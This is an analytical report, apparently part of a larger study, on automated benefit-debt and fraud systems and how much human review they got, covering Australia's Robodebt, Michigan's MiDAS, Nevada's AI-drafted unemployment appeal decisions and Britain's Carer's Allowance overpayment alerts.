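She owes nothing. If her employer had given the right dates, the software would have placed all her earnings between July and December and found no debt. But correct dates would not have protected a casual worker who earned nothing one fortnight and A$2,000 the next, because the software would have averaged the earnings to A$1,000 a fortnight.

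Replying to the letter did not necessarily help either. The website might prompt the shop assistant to confirm her employer's name and the A$26,000, which she would do because both are correct. The Royal Commission found that DHS did not warn people who confirmed such details that it would use their answer to average their earnings and raise a debt.

### Who reviewed the debt in each phase

In 2015 DHS ran a pilot and a manual version of the scheme. Staff handled these cases but did not have to establish what the recipient had actually earned. If the recipient did not reply, staff used the tax data to raise a debt. Only about 40 percent of people in the pilots made contact. The Royal Commission concluded that if the full scheme had the same response rate, 60 percent of the planned reviews would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on income averaging. DHS moved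 the scheme online without properly evaluating these results.

The online version, the Online Compliance Intervention, had a limited release in July 2016 and a full release that September. DHS went from about 1,000 recipients in the last part of the limited release to 20,000 letters a week, as many people as its officers had once reviewed in a year. The department expected most cases to go from letter to debt without an official reviewing them. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

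DHS was meanwhile moving experienced staff away from this work. A longtime employee of a Centrelink income and debts team described the change in the Blue Mountains Gazette's *They don't care about average Australians*. Staff moving to other jobs in the department were told that computer-based debt recovery would be more efficient and less prone to error. The employee said members of the unit had already warned officials that automated matching would produce incorrect debts.

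Officers who still worked on compliance may have had little power to correct the software. In January 2017 the human services minister, Alan Tudge, asked the head of DHS about a whistleblower's allegations. According to a summary quoted by the Royal Commission, the whistleblower alleged that officers were not allowed to check the software's results against evidence that the recipient or employer had already provided. If this was accurate, more time per case would not have allowed officers to make the most obvious check.

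DHS rejected such criticism at the time. In The New Daily's *Centrelink denies explosive new claims* (2017), DHS general manager Hank Jongen said that recipients could correct their details online. He added that some staff believed intensive one-on-one management was always necessary, but that DHS kept it for complex cases and people who needed it. DHS was also treating a case as resolved when the recipient didn't respond, which is different from reasonably giving difficult cases more staff time. Some of the recipients who didn't respond had moved house since they last claimed. The Royal Commission called DHS's public dismissal of the whistleblower specious, since the department had recognised the need for a manual check.

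According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), DHS paused the online system in January 2017 and resumed it later that year. Revised versions followed, called Employment Income Confirmation and Check and Update Past Income. Staff did much more of the work in these versions, which DHS had not planned. The Royal Commission describes the online component as an "abject failure". To cope with enquiries, DHS had to take on large numbers of people on short-term contracts or through labour-hire firms.

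Compliance officers from this period describe finalising reviews themselves, so a person closed at least some of the cases. This did not guarantee a substantive review, because DHS kept raising debts from averaged income alone until November 2019. An officer could handle a whole case and still raise a debt with no other evidence.

### The dispute over daily targets

The figure most often cited for the compliance teams comes from an unnamed officer on an external contract, quoted in YourLifeChoices' *Robo-debt whistleblowers lift the lid on the controversial scheme*: "It was three finalisations per day we needed and 15 per week." Staff said managers publicly shamed them every day if they had not finalised enough debts, and that the pressure led them to cut corners and make mistakes. They linked the targets to BOOST, a management system that DHS had introduced on the advice of paid consultants.

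A photograph from a Melbourne office shows a whiteboard with staff members' names beside figures, according to Crikey. Jongen replied that the whistleblowers had misrepresented the whiteboard and that its numbers "do not refer to debt targets". He denied that DHS required staff to finalise a prescribed number of reviews each week.

Several other documents bear on the dispute:

- The Robodebt Royal Commission's exhibit list includes a BOOST framework for the DHS compliance division, and reviews of how BOOST had worked, among papers from the consultancy PwC. BOOST was therefore real, but these titles do not show that it required three finalisations a day.
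- The labour-hire firm Chandler Macleod advertised for people to assess health and welfare payments who could "work towards and reach daily KPI's and targets" (key performance indicators). The firm would not tell Crikey whether the job was at DHS, but another of its advertisements was almost identical and named the department.
- Victoria Legal Aid (2019) cites a Guardian report of May 2019 in which staff claimed that Centrelink was still issuing incorrect debts to meet targets.
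- In The Canberra Times' *Centrelink robo debt public servants removed for asking too many questions*, Jongen answered a separate claim that staff had to raise six to ten debt notices a day. He said there was no quota, but that DHS had "service standard targets" for dealing with debts quickly, which might involve overtime, and that someone had apparently confused the two.

DHS denied requiring a number or setting a quota for debts, but it acknowledged targets for dealing with debts quickly. An officer whose daily total is on a whiteboard may treat a number as a requirement even if managers do not call it one. So at least some teams probably worked to targets. The evidence for exactly three a day is weaker because it comes from unnamed staff in press reports, and offices may have differed.

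Even if the figure is right, officers could have spent much longer than a few seconds on each case. Three finalisations in a 7.5-hour day leave an average of at most 2.5 hours for each, and six to ten debt notices leave at most 45 to 75 minutes. The actual averages would have been lower, because officers presumably also answered calls and worked on cases they could not yet finish. They also struggled with software that sometimes deleted income people had declared or counted the same earnings twice.

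A weekly target can discourage substantive review even when the time allowed for each case is generous. Two and a half hours may be enough to read a file, telephone the recipient and enter a decision, but an officer cannot finish a case while waiting for an employer to send payslips. Suppose it is Friday afternoon, and an officer has finalised thirteen cases and has three more waiting for payslips. If the rules allow income averaging, the officer can close two of the three that day and reach the weekly target of fifteen. Waiting for the payslips would take almost no working time, but it would leave the officer short of the target.

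The accounts also disagree about what counted towards the total. The officer in YourLifeChoices speaks of finalisations, which could include reviews that ended with no debt. According to Crikey, former officers said team leaders demanded a minimum of "15 debts raised a week by each person". A debt target would have been much more dangerous for recipients because, as with the Dutch target in euros, officers would have received no credit for clearing someone. Jongen, in the statement about the whiteboard, denied a debt target more clearly than a finalisation target.

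### What senior managers counted

The evidence of pressure for numbers is better at senior levels. The Royal Commission found that the scheme's decision-makers measured its success by how many reviews DHS completed and how much money it saved. Senior managers applied "intense pressure" throughout 2016, and DHS reported unprecedented numbers of reviews to the minister. Its briefings left out the concerns staff had raised and the system's problems.

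Karen Harfield, then the general manager for customer compliance, told the inquiry that by about September 2016 she knew DHS was averaging the income of more people than it had intended, according to The New Daily's *Top staff ‘resistant’ to Robodebt overhaul*. When she suggested a "major response", her deputy secretary, Malisa Golightly, reacted angrily, and Harfield could not persuade her to drop the direction to "deliver the numbers". Harfield said that senior staff resisted an overhaul because the government's budget targets required more interventions.

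Golightly had died before the hearing, so the inquiry could not hear her side. Harfield also had some interest in showing that she had tried to act, and she acknowledged giving higher priority to getting more recipients to respond online than to correcting the averaging. Even so, her account agrees with the Commission's findings about what managers measured.

The budget targets applied to DHS as a whole. Like the €25 million return that the Dutch benefits office had to produce, they gave managers a reason to keep a process going after they had learned of its faults. Harfield's evidence explains why DHS did not stop averaging in 2016, but it does not show how much work any individual officer had to finish in a day. The main evidence for that is still the whistleblowers' accounts.

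Jeannie-Marie Blake, a compliance officer, told the inquiry that she and her colleagues "were instructed to do the job and just get it done", with no care for accuracy. Her testimony is more useful than an anonymous quotation because she gave it under her own name to a public inquiry, but she described a general attitude and gave no number of cases.

### Reviewers without explanations or authority

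Recipients could ask DHS to reconsider a debt, and an authorised review officer would then re-examine the decision. Luke Baker did this work from 2014 to 2017. In InDaily's *Centrelink robodebt decisions ‘bizarre, magical’* (2023), he says that the debt team used to send an explanation of each debt, but not for Robodebt cases. He could find "no rationale" for how the debts had arisen. DHS did not train staff to review decisions based on averaging.

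Baker's evidence matters because his job was to catch mistakes that everyone else had missed. If the file had included an explanation of the calculation, he might have seen at once that the software had spread six months' pay over a year. Instead, he would have had to reconstruct the calculation before he could judge it, and a reviewer can spend a long time doing that without learning much. Missing information can therefore also leave reviewers short of time, and an agency that measured only hours per case would not discover the cause.

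Staff who recognised the problem had trouble getting anyone to act on it. Baker says that whenever he and his colleagues raised concerns, they were told the system was working as intended. Another witness, known to the inquiry by the pseudonym Ms Smith, had worked for Centrelink for more than 20 years. After she passed on what distressed customers were telling her, DHS formally cautioned her and stopped her from serving customers with debt-related issues. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, notes that Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the compliance branch, expressed reservations about a lack of testing as early as 2014, before the scheme began.

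Blake has since sued the Commonwealth in the Federal Court, as Neilson (2026) reports in *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*. Blake alleges that she objected to averaging because casual workers earned different amounts each fortnight. She says that around mid-2016 her team leader told her she could carry on with the work, ask for a transfer, or find a job outside the public service. She also alleges that her superiors checked more of her work than usual after she gave evidence to the inquiry in January 2023. The Commonwealth denies receiving her concerns about whether the scheme was lawful.

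These are allegations, and those Neilson reports concern how managers treated Blake rather than how many cases she had to finish. If true, they suggest she lacked authority more than time. She had already identified the fault in the method, and a smaller caseload would not have let her reject it.

The Robodebt Royal Commission also focused on whether staff could make themselves heard. It recommended that Services Australia, as DHS is now called, consult frontline staff when designing programmes and set up a process for reviewing their feedback. None of its 57 recommendations deals with compliance officers' caseloads or processing targets.

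### Whether more time would have helped

An officer who had to accept averaging could not have raised a lawful debt from it, however long the review took. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence. DHS would have needed to show that the person earned the same amount every fortnight over exactly the dates the employer had given. The Federal Court made a similar declaration in *Amato*, and the minister announced in November 2019 that DHS would stop raising debts based solely on the tax data. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

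The 2015 phase is the best evidence that the rule did more damage than the shortage of time. Staff handled those cases by hand, before the letters reached 20,000 a week, and DHS still had every reason to expect averaged debts whenever recipients failed to reply. A separate failure in senior management kept the rule in place. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior DHS manager, intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. The Commission investigated the conduct of six people in particular events, and its findings concern whether they misled others, not the workload of compliance teams.

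Yet the rule and the shortage of staff had the same origin. According to the Royal Commission, the predicted savings depended on keeping officials out of most cases. Averaging let DHS do this by supplying an earnings figure that nobody had to check.

A rough calculation suggests that wages were only part of the reason. At 2.5 hours each, the 866,857 planned reviews would have taken about 2.2 million hours, or 1,550 years of work at 1,400 productive hours a year. At A$100 per hour of staff time, that would have cost about A$217 million, while DHS expected gross savings of A$1.1 billion from those reviews. The 2.5 hours comes from the disputed target and the hourly cost is invented, so the result could be far off. But proper review could have cost several times as much and still been less than the expected savings, provided the debts were real. Officers who obtained payslips would have found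 that many of the debts were not real. The Commission concluded that DHS had overestimated both the number and size of the debts.

The handling of challenged debts also suggests that officers needed more than extra time. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard appeals against benefit decisions, set aside a number of debts because averaging alone could not prove them. DHS followed the tribunal's directions in those cases by obtaining other evidence, but it kept averaging everyone else's income. When another recipient brought a case called *Masterton* to the Federal Court in 2019, DHS chose to recalculate her debt to nil from other evidence rather than defend averaging before a judge. DHS could do a substantive review when a case required one, but to do the same for everybody, its officers would have needed both time to collect the evidence and permission to reject the average.

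## Unemployment agencies in the United States: audits and reversed fraud findings

Like DHS, Michigan's unemployment agency averaged people's earnings to calculate debts, but it also treated many of the resulting mismatches as fraud. It later re-examined more than 60,000 of its fraud findings, some made by software alone and others with an investigator involved. The agency reversed far more of the automated findings. Human review may have protected some claimants, but the two groups probably contained different kinds of cases, which could account for much of the gap.

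### From a wage mismatch to a fraud penalty

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) went live on 1 October 2013. Five former claimants later sued agency officials and contractors over it. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* describes how a case proceeded:

1. MiDAS compared benefit claims with the quarterly wages that employers had reported. If an employer gave no weekly breakdown, the software spread the total equally over the 13 weeks.
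2. If someone had received benefits in a quarter in which an employer had also paid them, MiDAS flagged the case as possible fraud.
3. MiDAS sent a questionnaire asking whether the claimant had intentionally given false information, and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. The second question had eight multiple-choice answers.
4. Claimants had 10 days to reply online or 14 days by post. If they missed the deadline, the default finding was intentional fraud. Those who replied could still end up with a fraud finding by choosing "I needed the money", even if they had denied any intent to deceive.
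5. MiDAS issued a demand for the overpayment and a penalty. The penalty was twice the overpayment if that was under $500, and otherwise four times. Interest ran at 1 percent a month.
6. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, the agency could collect the money from tax refunds and wages.

Khadija Cole, one of the five, received a notice stating that she had earned exactly $733.45 in every week from early April to late June 2014. MiDAS calculated an overpayment of $362 for each of the 13 weeks, or $4,706, and added a penalty of $18,824. She said she never saw the questionnaire, although someone had often logged in to her online account. She later admitted fraud in a bankruptcy settlement, so her case is a better example of how MiDAS calculated debts than of a false accusation.

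Failing to reply was poor evidence of fraud. MiDAS reviewed claims from the previous six years, so it sent questionnaires to people who had stopped claiming long ago. It emailed them to check their accounts but did not mention fraud. When letters came back undelivered, MiDAS kept using the same addresses.

The U.S. Department of Labor reported in November 2015 that Michigan's unemployment agency was finding fraud, often because a claimant had not replied, without having staff assess credibility and intent. It also criticised the agency for establishing some overpayments from averaged wages. The agency had turned off automated fraud decisions in August 2015.

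### Which cases a person reviewed

The five claimants first alleged that the agency had hardly ever used human review. They later dropped that claim and argued that the review was cursory. Each time a case moved to a new stage, MiDAS recorded the employee's username, or the word "batch" if the software had moved it, so the case files offer some evidence of whether a person was involved.

The same court's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC* examines these records. An agency witness said that an examiner had made the fraud findings against Kristen Mendyk. An employee had opened her cases, but "batch" issued the decisions and closed the cases within several seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. Those seconds are the software's processing time, not a reviewer's handling time.

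In Michelle Davison's file, by contrast, employees' names appear beside every stage but one, and an examiner swore that he had decided the case and that his manager had approved it. But the agency had sent the questionnaire to an address where, Davison said, she was probably no longer living, and a later notice sent there was returned. She then gave the agency the address of a homeless shelter, but it did not resend the questionnaire before finding her guilty of fraud in January 2015. She won a late appeal in May 2017. Her memory of the dates was poor, but the returned notice was in the agency's own records.

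Davison's case had a named examiner and a manager's approval, but the review appears to have been nominal. The agency's rules are enough to explain this, though the examiner may also have been short of time. Employees who decided cases by hand used the same "logic trees" as the software, and these required a fraud finding whenever someone failed to reply. More time could have changed the result only if the examiner had used it to find the claimant and get a reply.

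CSG Government Solutions, which advised the agency on fraud detection, had recommended that MiDAS propose a decision for an examiner to accept or reject. A rejection would go to a manager for approval. An examiner would have reviewed every case, but rejecting a decision would have taken more work than accepting it, as it did for the hypothetical reviewer with forty flags a day. CSG also urged the agency to "reverse the current Agency culture", in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought it too punitive. Staff had apparently been using their judgment in claimants' favour.

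Neither opinion's account of the facts gives figures for staff cuts, caseloads or processing targets. Both attribute the automation to a search for efficiency and timeliness, which may well have included saving staff, but they do not show that examiners were too busy to review cases. They better support the finding that the agency built a process that could reach a fraud decision without an examiner.

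It is hard to establish how many cases nobody reviewed. The agency agreed to review findings from the period when it settled another lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, in February 2017. It estimated that only about 14.8 percent of them might have come from what the plaintiffs called "auto-adjudication". Yet its parent body, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, classed 40,195 of 62,784 re-examined cases (64 percent) as resolved by computer in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (August 2017). The lower estimate may have covered only cases in which software did every step, while the higher count may have included cases like Mendyk's, which an employee opened and the software decided. The higher figure is more useful for judging human review, because an employee who opens a case does not necessarily weigh the evidence in it.

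### What the state auditors examined

The Michigan Office of the Auditor General's *Archive 2016* lists an audit of MiDAS released in February and one of claimant services released in April. The April audit found that the agency needed to do more to obtain and consider supporting information before deciding that someone had lied, and to give people the facts and reasoning behind the accusation. The auditors rated this a "material condition", their most serious category. They rated the problems with the agency's handling of undelivered mail as less serious.

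FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports the February audit's finding that judges upheld the agency in 8 percent of appealed fraud cases and 21 percent of other appeals. They reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the other 92 percent of those appealed fraud cases. Some of those outcomes fall short of finding the claimant innocent, and people with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal. For a later period, the year to September 2016, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency says judges reversed or modified 41 percent of all the agency's decisions.

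The audit also charted the backlog of appeals from June 2013, a few months before MiDAS started, to the summer of 2015. The backlog rose over that period and peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015.

These audit findings concern evidence, explanations, mail and appeals. Neither the court's account nor FOX 17's includes handling times or caseloads per examiner. Rushed work could explain the complaint about supporting information, but staff may also have followed the logic trees and had no reason to look further.

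### Reversal rates with and without an investigator

The most widely reported reversal rate for MiDAS, 93 percent, comes from the agency's 2016 review of automated findings. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*, the agency found no fraud in 20,965 of those cases, which implies that it reviewed about 22,500.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) describes a review of about 28,000 cases in which staff had had some involvement. By then the agency had finished reviewing 14,454 cases and had reversed 6,872 of those, or 47.5 percent. The final figures came out in August.

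| Findings under review | Re-examined | Reversed | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated, 2016 review | about 22,500 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Some staff involvement, by May 2017 | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |
| Decided by computer, final count | 40,195 | about 34,200 | 85% |
| Referred to an investigator, final count | 22,589 | about 9,900 | 44% |

The final rates of 85 and 44 percent are better to use because they cover the completed review, though they leave out 4,955 cases that appeals had already settled. The court put the number of people affected at 67,740, but that is almost exactly the sum of the settled and re-examined cases, so it probably counts cases rather than people. The agency counted 49,910 people.

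The group with staff involvement also shrank from about 28,000 cases in the May announcement to 22,589 in August, while the automated group grew by more than 17,000. The agency did not explain these changes in either announcement. If all the cases from the 2016 review stayed in the automated group, the agency reversed about 75 percent of the cases it added to that group. The gap between the two groups' reversal rates therefore depends partly on how the agency sorted the cases.

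A larger problem is that the examiners overturned every fraud finding that rested on a claimant's failure to respond, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. They could do this without learning anything about the claimant. Such findings were probably much more common in the automated group. The U.S. Department of Labor had found that most of the fraud cases it checked were automated decisions against people who had not returned the questionnaire. By contrast, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the other group as cases that had involved contact with the claimant.

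This difference could produce the whole gap. Suppose examiners reversed every finding based on silence and 40 percent of all other findings, whether or not an investigator had worked on them. If 75 percent of the automated findings and 7 percent of the rest were based on silence, the reversal rates would be 85 percent and 44 percent, even if the investigators had not improved any decisions. The shares are invented, but a split like this is plausible.

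When a claimant has not replied, an investigator who finds her new address and phones her can get an explanation. Researchers who compared only claimants who had replied would miss this benefit of human review. They would need to know which claimants had replied before an investigator took over, and how the agency chose the cases it referred, since it may have sent investigators the cases with better evidence.

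A claimant could also still owe money after a reversal. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency says that in most reversals the person had received too much in benefits but had not intended to commit fraud. In the May figures, only 13 percent of reversed cases led to a refund, partly because the agency had often not collected any of the penalty. The review was also not independent, because the agency was re-examining its own decisions.

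### Why findings that involved staff failed

The May announcement gives reasons for the 6,872 reversals in cases that had involved staff, which tell us more about human review than the gap between the groups does. In 72 percent of these cases, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter. Its examiners reversed these findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers were often slow or unwilling to provide one. As with Robodebt, people had worked on the cases, but under a rule that allowed weak evidence.

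In another 15 percent, the agency reached the claimant and obtained new information. In 7.5 percent, the information had arrived after the original decision. These two groups total about 1,550 findings, or 11 percent of the cases re-examined by that point. They are the best evidence from Michigan that trying harder to contact people, or waiting longer for their answers, would have changed results, though only the extra contact would have taken much staff time.

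Missing data may have made the software's decisions worse. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records that point to a major fault in importing data, which meant that MiDAS often accused people without all the necessary information. An examiner relying on the same screen would have lacked the same information.

After August 2015 the agency required trained staff to investigate and decide every fraud case. Michigan later prohibited fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. Like the laws Green surveyed, this ban does not specify how much a person must do. The 44 percent reversal rate is a reason to worry about this gap, since all of those cases had gone to an investigator for review or action.

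### Pandemic claims and the limits of manual review

The pandemic soon made it impossible for staff to examine every suspicious claim. Weekly claims rose about 77-fold, from about 5,000 to a peak of more than 388,000, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency. The agency's staff grew less than fivefold during 2020, from around 650 to nearly 3,000.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency moved its entire Investigations Division from fraud work to other duties on 28 March 2020, according to its reply to a later state audit, *Performance Audit Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023). A few investigators returned on 22 May, but the division was not back at full strength until January 2021.

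According to a letter and consultants' report from the Michigan Department of Labor and Economic Opportunity (2020), the agency also switched off many of its fraud filters in April 2020 because of concerns that they were stopping too many legitimate claims. In May it stopped payment on 640,000 claims because it could not verify people's identities. Resolving them manually at the usual pace would have taken at least twelve months. The agency instead loosened its identity checks until July.

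MiDAS had turned unanswered questions into fraud findings, but in 2020 the agency, short of reviewers, relaxed its identity checks and let more claims through. This got money to people who urgently needed it, but also to criminals using stolen identities. The agency cites an outside report estimating that it paid $2.7–2.8 billion on claims involving likely impostors between March and October 2020. For several weeks, a programming error also contributed by letting people receive a first payment before the fraud software had screened their claim.

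WKAR's *State audit finds unemployment agency practices made it vulnerable to fraud* (2022) reports that the agency had not properly checked the backgrounds of more than 5,500 new workers or ensured that all new employees finished their training. The agency agreed with the findings, and its director, Julia Dale, attributed some of the failures to rapid hiring and complex new federal programmes. A formula that counts only reviewers and hours would count an untrained recruit the same as an experienced investigator.

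### Closed cases as evidence of review

Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Unemployment agency undercalculated penalties for fraud* reports the state auditors' figures for January 2020 to 8 December 2022. The agency recorded 300,000 fraud referrals and closed 99.9 percent of them after manual review. The article also reports 2.1 million fraud investigations, of which 72.7 percent were closed, partly through rules in MiDAS. About 800,000 were still open.

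Those last figures are inconsistent as written. If 72.7 percent of 2.1 million investigations had closed, about 573,000 would have remained open. The 2.1 million is probably the number closed, which would make the total about 2.9 million and leave roughly 800,000 open, matching the article.

A closure rate of 99.9 percent shows only that nearly all cases left the queue, not how thoroughly reviewers checked them or how many claimants they cleared. A reviewer may have telephoned the claimant and read payroll records, or may have closed the case after checking a single field. No published staffing figure covers just the referrals, so even a rough average of the time available for each would be guesswork. Investigations that MiDAS closed under a rule may have received no human handling time.

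The auditors' samples provide some evidence that the quality of investigations was poor. Investigators had made no attempt to identify who submitted fraudulent claims in 70 percent of sampled cases, and no attempt to recover money in 96.7 percent. The agency objected that the auditors had deliberately picked five claims tied to organised crime, which were not typical of its work. That may be fair for part of the audit, but a rate of 96.7 percent cannot come from only five cases. The samples show whether the agency pursued fraud, not how often it suspected honest people.

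The same reply shows how much the agency's treatment of missing information had changed since 2015. State law now required a weekly breakdown of earnings before the agency could find that someone had lied about wages, so the agency could not find fraud if the employer did not supply one. In some matches against records of newly hired workers, staff found claimants "not ineligible" partly because neither the claimant nor the employer had replied. Under MiDAS, a missing reply had led to a fraud penalty. An overloaded reviewer who gave up after one unanswered letter would therefore probably not have harmed the claimant in 2022, as they would have in 2014.

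Nearly half of those new-hire matches were still open at the end of 2022, after an average of 316 days. The agency replied that it had three years to decide them and gave priority to large sums, cases with responses and cases close to the deadline. It admitted that it had not set metrics for some kinds of case processing. Its staff may have felt pressure, but the reply contains no evidence of a fixed daily or weekly target like the one Robodebt officers described.

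More broadly, the agency argued that the audit dwelt on old problems and ignored the scale of the emergency. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency added in *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) that more than 80 temporary employees were working through past and current fraud cases. At a legislative hearing reported in WEMU's *House lawmakers hear from OAG, UIA over fifth pandemic-related unemployment audit*, Dale blamed staff shortages, frequent leadership changes and the faulty computer system.

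The agency opened more cases as it added staff, so the workload did not fall in proportion to the added staff. It opened 7,782 investigations in 2019 and 30,938 in part of 2023 into unreported earnings or whether claimants were really unemployed. The agency attributed much of the increase to its own efforts, including more matching against other government databases.

### Nevada's AI-drafted appeal decisions

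Nevada has tried to speed up decisions on unemployment appeals, where claimants can get earlier mistakes corrected. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), weekly claims there rose from about 20,000 to 200,000 during the pandemic and left an enormous backlog. *Transforming Public Service* (2025), from the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation, lists limited staffing as one of the constraints on timely appeal decisions.

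The department worked with Google on a tool that reads the transcript of an appeal hearing and drafts a decision. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* explains that the tool retrieves material from a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals, which a language model uses to write the draft. A state employee then approves or edits it. The department planned for a committee to watch for bias and invented facts, meeting weekly during development and quarterly once the tool was in use.

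*Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026), an Associated Press story from 10 March carried by the Arab Times, reports that disappointing accuracy had delayed the $2.6 million project and that the department was now introducing the tool. An undated opinion piece in The Nevada Independent describes the tool as already in use, with an employee reviewing each draft. The delay is mildly reassuring because it suggests the department was checking accuracy before relying on the drafts.

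The promised time savings are harder to reconcile with careful review. Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* reports a hope that the work will take five minutes instead of several hours, and quotes a critic who thought this was possible only "if the review is very cursory". *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) similarly raises the concern that employees might feel pressed to approve drafts in haste. In May 2025, Route Fifty later reported a more modest claim that the process was four times faster. This was well before the 2026 rollout, so the figure presumably came from testing.

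A decision that used to take three hours would take 45 minutes if it were made "four times quicker", which might be enough time to read the draft and check the disputed points against the transcript. Five minutes might be enough for an official who had just conducted the hearing and remembered the testimony, but it would be very little time for someone who knew the case only from the draft.

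## British benefits: alerts left unread and a check removed

Agencies short of reviewers sometimes leave flags unread or skip a step instead of hurrying sign-off. Lipsky described both as responses to overload. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) left about half its earnings alerts on Carer's Allowance unopened, and some carers ran up large debts without knowing it. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, stopped Child Benefit for nearly 24,000 families after dropping a check that it thought too difficult for its temporary staff.

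### Why DWP opened only half its alerts

Carer's Allowance goes to people who spend at least 35 hours a week caring for someone on a disability benefit. In 2024–25 it paid £81.90 a week to carers who earned no more than £151 a week after tax and certain expenses. DWP receives pay data from HMRC, and since 2018 its software has produced an alert when a carer's pay appears to exceed the limit. The alert does not prove an overpayment, so an investigator has to check details such as expenses and may need to contact the carer.

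*Carer's Allowance* (2024), a report by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, gives figures for 2022–23. DWP received about 1.9 million alerts and prioritised 386,000 of them. Grouping alerts about the same person produced 107,500 cases. Staff investigated 50,000 of these, or 47 percent, and detected or prevented an overpayment in 12,600, a quarter of those investigated. The system deleted any case that nobody had investigated within 187 days.

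DWP said it would have had to move staff from other work to investigate more alerts. But government auditors found in July 2024 that DWP had set staffing to meet a savings target, which it could do by investigating about half the alerts. DWP estimated that it saved £33.0 million in 2022–23, against a target of £22.3 million. The number of investigators fell from 71 in 2021–22 to 61 in 2023–24. Once managers had met the target, it gave them little reason to open the remaining alerts, unlike the Dutch target in euros, which gave managers a reason to keep finding debts.

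Assuming 1,400 productive hours a year, the 64 investigators employed in 2022–23 would have had about 1 hour 50 minutes for each case they investigated. If they had investigated every case, they would have had 50 minutes for each. These averages suggest that DWP preserved time for some cases by not investigating the others.

Money alone does not explain the decision. At the same cost per case, investigating the other 57,400 would have cost about £2.5 million. Even if each had saved only a tenth as much as the cases staff did investigate, together they would have saved about £3.8 million. The cost figure may leave out later work, such as collecting debts.

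DWP's software was supposed to put the most productive alerts first. Sayce (2025) explains in the government-commissioned *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* that it ranked them by the type of alert and how often the carer was paid, not by how far the pay exceeded the limit. In 2024–25 DWP processed 76 percent of alerts, yet the share of investigations that detected or prevented an overpayment stayed close to its earlier level, at 29 percent. If the ranking had been good, that share should have fallen as staff reached alerts lower in the queue. If the unread cases of 2022–23 were as productive as the others, they included about 14,000 overpayments, though staff may have found some of these after a later alert.

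### How £2 a week becomes a debt of over £4,000

Suppose a carer's pay rises in April 2024 to £153 a week after deductions, £2 over the limit. She is paid monthly and does not realise she has to report the change.

1. Her first payslip at the new rate triggers an alert, which joins the queue.
2. Carer's Allowance is all or nothing, so she is no longer entitled to any of it. The overpayment grows by £81.90 a week.
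3. Each new payslip adds another alert to her case and restarts the 187-day clock. The system never deletes the case, but nobody opens it.
4. An investigator reaches it after 52 weeks, when she owes 52 × £81.90 = £4,258.80. Her earnings exceeded the limit by £104 over the whole year.
5. DWP may add a £50 penalty for failing to report the change.

If an investigator had opened the case after four weeks, she would have owed £327.60 and could have reduced her hours. If she had spent £2 a week on expenses that DWP allows, such as some of the cost of replacement care, she would have owed nothing. The real loss can also be smaller for carers on Universal Credit, the main means-tested benefit, because DWP may owe them more Universal Credit for the same weeks. But DWP's systems do not make that adjustment automatically.

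Sayce heard of one alert that had stayed in the system for more than five years. Most overpayments were much smaller than the one in the example. The average new overpayment fell from £1,471 in 2019–20 to £988 in 2023–24, according to the National Audit Office, which suggests that DWP was finding them earlier. That year, 3,386 were still above £3,000, including 339 above £10,000.

### Rules that more staff would not have fixed

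Unread alerts made debts larger, but they did not cause carers to exceed the earnings limit. Sayce found that DWP had detected an earnings-related overpayment for one in five working carers on the benefit between 2019 and 2024. She blamed the overpayments mainly on rules that carers could not follow, especially those on averaging earnings.

A carer who earns £100 one week and £200 the next averages £150, which is within the limit. If DWP judges each week separately, she loses the allowance every other week, and a year's overpayment comes to £2,129.40. Regulations allowed DWP to average fluctuating earnings, but its 2020 guidance was so restrictive that staff told Sayce they hardly ever did. This was roughly the opposite of the mistake in Robodebt, which created false debts by averaging earnings that the law required officials to assess fortnight by fortnight.

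A full team of investigators following this guidance would have opened the carer's alert promptly, which would have made her debt smaller, but they would still have taken away money she was entitled to. The pay data do not seem to have caused the error, since Sayce found no evidence of mistakes in them.

In DWP's *Government Response to the Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments*, published alongside the review in November 2025, ministers admitted that the averaging guidance had been wrong since 2015 and accepted 38 of the 40 recommendations in full or in part. In *Progress on responding to the recommendations from the Independent Review*, Timms (2026), the minister responsible, announced that DWP would start reassessing more than 200,000 cases that April. He expected about 25,000 carers to have debts reduced, cancelled or refunded, so DWP expects most of the decisions to stand.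 Centre for Care's *Accountability and action at last for unpaid carers with Carer's Allowance overpayments* (2026) criticises the update for dealing almost exclusively with the reassessment, when Sayce had found wider failures. The reassessment was still under way in October, according to a ministerial answer in UK Parliament's *Carer's Allowance* (2026).

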